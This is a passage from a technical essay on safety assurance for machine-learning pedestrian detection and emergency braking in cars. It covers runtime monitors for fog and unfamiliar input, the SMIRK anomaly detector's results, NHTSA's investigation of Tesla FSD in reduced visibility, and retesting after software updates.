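where *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* the total number of encounters. Suppose a team catalogues 10,000 encounters recorded on public roads, finds 40 kinds that occur once, and builds tests for every kind in the catalogue. About 0.4 percent of future encounters will still be of a kind it has never tested. A cautious developer can assume that the system fails in all of them and add 0.4 percent to the claimed failure rate. This would be one way to make the estimate of unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 calls for.

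The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts the encounters. If "pedestrian with umbrella" counts as a separate kind, more kinds will have been seen only once, and the estimated unseen share will rise. The method also assumes that future roads resemble the recorded ones. If a city introduces delivery robots after the recordings, no estimate based on those recordings will account for them.

Developers can also release a system gradually and track how often new kinds of encounter appear. A falling rate suggests that the catalogue of known encounters is becoming more complete, but only for the regions and seasons in which the cars have driven. Another proposal is to add a monitor that detects unfamiliar input during driving and makes the car respond cautiously. This reduces the risk only if the monitor works in conditions that its developers did not sample.

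## Recognising conditions the system cannot handle

A developer who can't show that a braking system works in dense fog can instead argue that the car recognises dense fog and responds safely. This requires evidence that a runtime monitor, which checks during driving whether the model's input or output can be trusted, detects the fog early enough. The car's response must also leave people safer than if the system had kept operating normally.

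Suppose 0.5 percent of encounters happen in conditions where the system always fails, and a monitor recognises the conditions in 90 percent of those encounters. The system then fails without warning in 0.05 percent of all encounters. In the other 0.45 percent, the driver gets a warning but has no working AEB, so these encounters are not safe either. The safety case should count the two groups separately.

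### Checking the sensors and the view

The simplest monitors check for a blocked sensor. While the car is moving, almost every part of the camera image should keep changing, so software can divide the image into tiles and flag any tile that stays blurred or unchanged for several seconds. This works less well at night, when a tile of black sky hardly changes. For lidar, software can count returns. In Sezgin and colleagues' test hall, an alarm set at 5,000 ground points would have detected the dense fog but not the rain.

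A camera can also estimate visibility from the way contrast grows as the car approaches an object. Under the Koschmieder model, if a road sign has contrast *C*₁ at distance *d*₁ and *C*₂ at a shorter distance *d*₂, the density of the fog is

β = ln(*C*₂/*C*₁) / (*d*₁ − *d*₂)

If the contrast doubles between 60 m and 40 m, β is 0.035 per metre, and visibility is about 87 m. A detector that needs 20 percent of the original contrast would find a pedestrian at about 46 m, and on a wet road the car could stop in time from at most 69 km/h. The software can compare this limit with the car's speed. The method assumes steady lighting, so it fails at night, when the sign gets brighter as the headlamps approach. Taylor and colleagues also found that fog was hard to recognise in practice with their camera-based estimators.

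Another monitor counts how often two sensors disagree. In the earlier example, a camera and a lidar each miss 2 percent of objects in clear air and 40 percent in fog. If their errors are independent within each condition, they disagree about 3.9 percent of objects in clear air and 48 percent in fog. An alarm that goes off when they disagree about at least three of the last ten objects then has a 0.6 percent chance of going off for any given ten objects in clear air and a 93 percent chance in fog. Disagreements about parked cars and road signs can therefore reveal the fog, but they cannot reveal a pedestrian whom both sensors have missed.

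Some monitors measure the learned model's uncertainty. A common method is to train several copies of the model from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If three copies score the same box 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the detection may be unreliable. But if every copy misses a person, there is no box and so there are no scores to compare. Copies trained on the same images also share the gaps in those images, so they may all miss someone lying on the road.

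### Detecting unfamiliar input

A more general monitor compares new images with the training data, without needing to know what has changed. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied a method of this kind, SafeML, to a simulated convoy of vehicles that read traffic signs. For each of the three colour channels, SafeML calculates the Wasserstein distance *W* between the new image and the training data. This is the smallest average shift that would turn one set of values into the other. It then draws *B* random resamples and calculates

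*p* = (number of resamples at least as far from the training data as the new image) / *B*

The software treats the image as unreliable if *p* is 0.01 or less in any channel. If the test is well calibrated, about 1 percent of familiar images will fail in each channel, so the software may reject up to 3 percent of them. At ten images a second, that would be up to 18 false alarms a minute. A car would therefore need to wait for the alarm to persist before acting on it, which would delay its response.

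SMIRK's anomaly detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. It works in four steps:

1. The pedestrian detector draws a box around a possible pedestrian, and the software stretches the contents to a fixed shape.
2. The first half of the autoencoder compresses this crop to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size.
3. The second half rebuilds the crop from those numbers.
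4. The software compares the original pixel values *x*ᵢ with the rebuilt ones *x*′ᵢ and rejects the object if the average squared difference is above 0.004:

*E* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The autoencoder was trained on images of three people in ordinary clothes, so it should rebuild similar people well and most other objects badly. Borg and colleagues chose the limit so that the number of rejections in the validation images roughly matched the number of outliers. The only outlier in the development data was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23 percent of the images. If the share was the same in the 27,843 validation images, the limit depends on about 64 images of a cylinder.

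On the verification data within 80 m, the detector cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, mostly by rejecting the construction worker. The developers' internal test had not revealed this problem, because the detector added only 20 misses there while cutting false positives from 444 to 13.

All the additional misses were within 50 m of the car. Most were in the results for male pedestrians, and the construction worker was the only adult man in that data set, though Borg and colleagues don't name him as the cause. If the three figures appear equally often, he is in about 30,700 images within 50 m, and the anomaly detector rejected him in about 8 percent of them. This exceeds SMIRK's 7 percent limit on misses. The system passed because the limit applied to the average across all three figures, which the woman and the boy brought down to 3.2 percent.

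SMIRK still braked for the construction worker in all four closed-loop tests that included him, but four runs are too few to be reassuring.

SMIRK's policy for rejected objects makes these errors more serious. Once the detector rejects an object, the software ignores it for the rest of the approach, whatever later images show. This is sensible for a traffic cone, but one odd image of a real person could prevent braking. A developer could instead require several rejections in a row, or allow later images to reverse the decision.

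The detector also couldn't tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. Below 9 km/h, a stationary object is already within 10 m when the four-second gate opens, so the detector never checks it.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder whole images. It showed promise in recognising nightfall and heavy fog, which change the entire picture, but could not pick out the simple shapes, because a small object barely changes the average error. For example, a cube 1 m wide at 40 m covers about 0.14 percent of the image from SMIRK's camera. If the squared error is 0.1 on the cube and 0.002 everywhere else, the average over the whole image is 0.0021, compared with 0.002 without the cube. In a crop that contains only the cube, the average is 0.1. The team therefore switched to crops, which made the monitor better at rejecting shapes but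 removed its view of the surroundings. A developer could run both versions, using whole images to judge whether the car has left its ODD and crops to judge individual objects.

SMIRK's monitor also examines only objects that the model has reported as pedestrians. It can cancel braking but can't detect a pedestrian the model missed, so it supports only the claim about false braking. A monitor that examines the whole image could support the claim about missed detections if it recognises the conditions that cause them. To test this, the developer can leave one known condition, such as snow, out of the monitor's development data and check whether snow triggers the alarm. Repeating this for each known condition gives some indication of how the monitor would handle an unknown one.

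### What AEB can do with an alarm

An automated car that recognises fog can slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it detects obstacles. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

where *d* is the detection distance, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. If the car detects obstacles at 30 m on a wet road, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², it should drive no faster than 54 km/h.

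Yang and colleagues simulated a car that adapts in this way. Every two seconds, an image model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting. The software uses these labels to estimate grip and to score how reliably the car can perceive the road ahead. A lower score increases the following distance. Updating every two seconds is fast enough to adjust the speed as fog thickens, but far too slow for an emergency. The model has only three weather labels (clear, heavy rain and dense fog), so it can't identify spray or light fog. The convoy in Arshadizadeh and colleagues' simulation has a similar range of responses. It can drive cautiously, slow down, or switch to a simpler cruise-control mode when the learned model is unreliable.

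When a person is driving, automatic emergency braking (AEB) does nothing until a collision is imminent, so it can't slow the car in advance for conditions it can't handle. It also can't hand over to the driver at the last second, because a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake travels 44 m at 80 km/h before the car starts to slow. If AEB switches itself off, the driver gets a warning but loses the protection, often in the weather where it is most needed. The US standard requires a warning light for malfunctions that the system detects.

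Leaving a weakened system on may be safer than switching it off. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h on a wet road in fog does not detect a stationary vehicle until it is 30 m away. Automatic braking can't prevent the collision, but it cuts the impact speed to 63 km/h and the kinetic energy by 38 percent. If the system switched itself off in the fog and the driver did not react, the car would hit at 80 km/h.

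Withdrawal makes sense when false braking in poor visibility would cause more harm than the weakened system would prevent. For example, suppose that over a million kilometres in fog the system would prevent eight serious crashes, and that one in 100 false braking events causes a serious crash. The system would do more harm than good if it braked falsely more than 800 times over that distance. A developer who programs AEB to withdraw should support the decision with measured rates of this kind, because without them withdrawal mainly removes difficult conditions from the test results.

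A warning is most useful when fog begins, minutes before any emergency, because the driver can still slow down. It must also be rare enough that drivers take it seriously. If the car has adaptive cruise control, the developer can use the same visibility estimate to lower the cruising speed, so that AEB needs less distance to stop the car.

### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone, and a "degradation detection system" is supposed to recognise when their view is impaired and warn the driver. FSD is not AEB, but like AEB it depends on this kind of monitor for its safety in fog and glare.

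The US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA asked whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and whether there had been similar crashes. It also asked when and why Tesla had updated the software, and how it had assessed the updates' effect on safety.

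Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, with six more crashes under review. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the monitor, which is meant to warn when detection becomes unreliable, failed at the same time as the detector.

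Tesla updated the degradation detection system after the pedestrian's death. Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, and it might not have prevented those three. NHTSA also believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes, because limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 earlier. The opening document describes the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

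In July, NHTSA requested more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including on whether FSD alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. According to ifeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, the request also covers a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Drivers may overlook a silent yellow alert even if the monitor triggers it in time.

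Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the analysis as current in October 2026. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page are either completely redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The public findings also don't include how many times FSD recognised poor visibility and warned the driver in time, so nobody can calculate the monitor's success rate from them.

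### Evidence from cars on the road

After releasing the system, a developer can collect data from far more driving than any test programme could cover. False braking is easier to find than a missed pedestrian, because the car records each braking event and whether the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. The car logs no event when it fails to detect a pedestrian, but a developer can search for moments when the driver braked or swerved hard and AEB did nothing, then examine the sensor recordings. This search will still miss pedestrians who stepped out of the way in time and crashes in which the recording was lost.

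The developer should decide before release which results will lead it to re-examine the safety case. For false braking, the trigger can be a number of events that would be unlikely if the claimed rate were true. If the claim allows one event per million kilometres and the fleet drives 20 million kilometres a week, the expected number is 20 events a week. If events are independent, 30 or more would occur in about 2 percent of weeks.

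Separate triggers for each condition reveal problems that would not be visible in the total. If 1 percent of the driving is in rain at night, the expected number of events there is 0.2 a week, and two or more would also occur by chance in about 2 percent of weeks. Two events in night rain are therefore about as suspicious as 30 across all driving. With 20 such conditions, though, a false alarm would occur in roughly one week out of three, so the developer needs stricter limits or a second week of data before drawing conclusions.

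The severity of reports, as well as their number, should determine when the safety case is reopened. NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas despite hundreds of complaints, citing the low hazard, but escalated the visibility investigation based on nine crashes. A single death in conditions the safety case claims to cover should be enough to reopen it, as should a kind of object that nobody listed or a sudden rise in monitor alarms in one region.

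Tesla's labelling problem shows that a developer has to arrange, before release, for each record to include the software version, the weather, the light and the state of the monitor. The developer also needs the distance driven in each condition, because otherwise a fall in reports might only reflect a mild winter.

### What to test again after an update

An update may correct one failure and cause another, so the developer has to work out which evidence still applies. A reasonable minimum would be:

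| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Misses and false braking in every condition cell; closed-loop tests |
| Pedestrian detector retrained | All of the above, plus processing time, the anomaly detector's results and a sample of track tests |
| Anomaly detector retrained, or its limit changed | Misses and false positives with and without it, especially for unfamiliar people; closed-loop tests |
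| New camera or camera position | Everything, using images from the new camera |
| Brake control software | Closed-loop and track tests |

The anomaly detector needs retesting even if only the pedestrian detector has changed. In SMIRK, the anomaly detector is an autoencoder that receives the part of the image inside the pedestrian detector's box. A retrained pedestrian detector may draw that box slightly wider, which changes the crop and its reconstruction error. The unchanged anomaly detector could then reject people it used to accept.

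SMIRK's published material could serve as a list of tests to repeat after the system changes, although Borg and colleagues don't propose this. It includes 208,884 verification images and 76 scripted closed-loop runs, which a computer can repeat cheaply. Road and track tests cost far more, so a carmaker will want to repeat only some of them. That can be justified after a change to a single threshold, but it is harder to justify after retraining, which can change the model's response to any image.

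The developer should compare the old and new models on the same encounters. Suppose the old model misses 60 pedestrians in 3,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 45. The new model may have fixed 35 of the old misses but added 20 new ones. If most of the 20 are children at night, the update has made the car more dangerous for them, even though it misses fewer pedestrians overall.

Verification data also become less useful each time they are reused. If each inadequate version of a model has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the developer keeps retraining and testing until one passes, the chance that at least one of 14 inadequate versions will pass is 51 percent. The chance is higher if the engineers study the failures between attempts, because the test data then influence the training. The developer therefore needs fresh encounters for each major update. Recordings from customers'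 cars can provide these if someone independent of the development team selects and labels the recordings.
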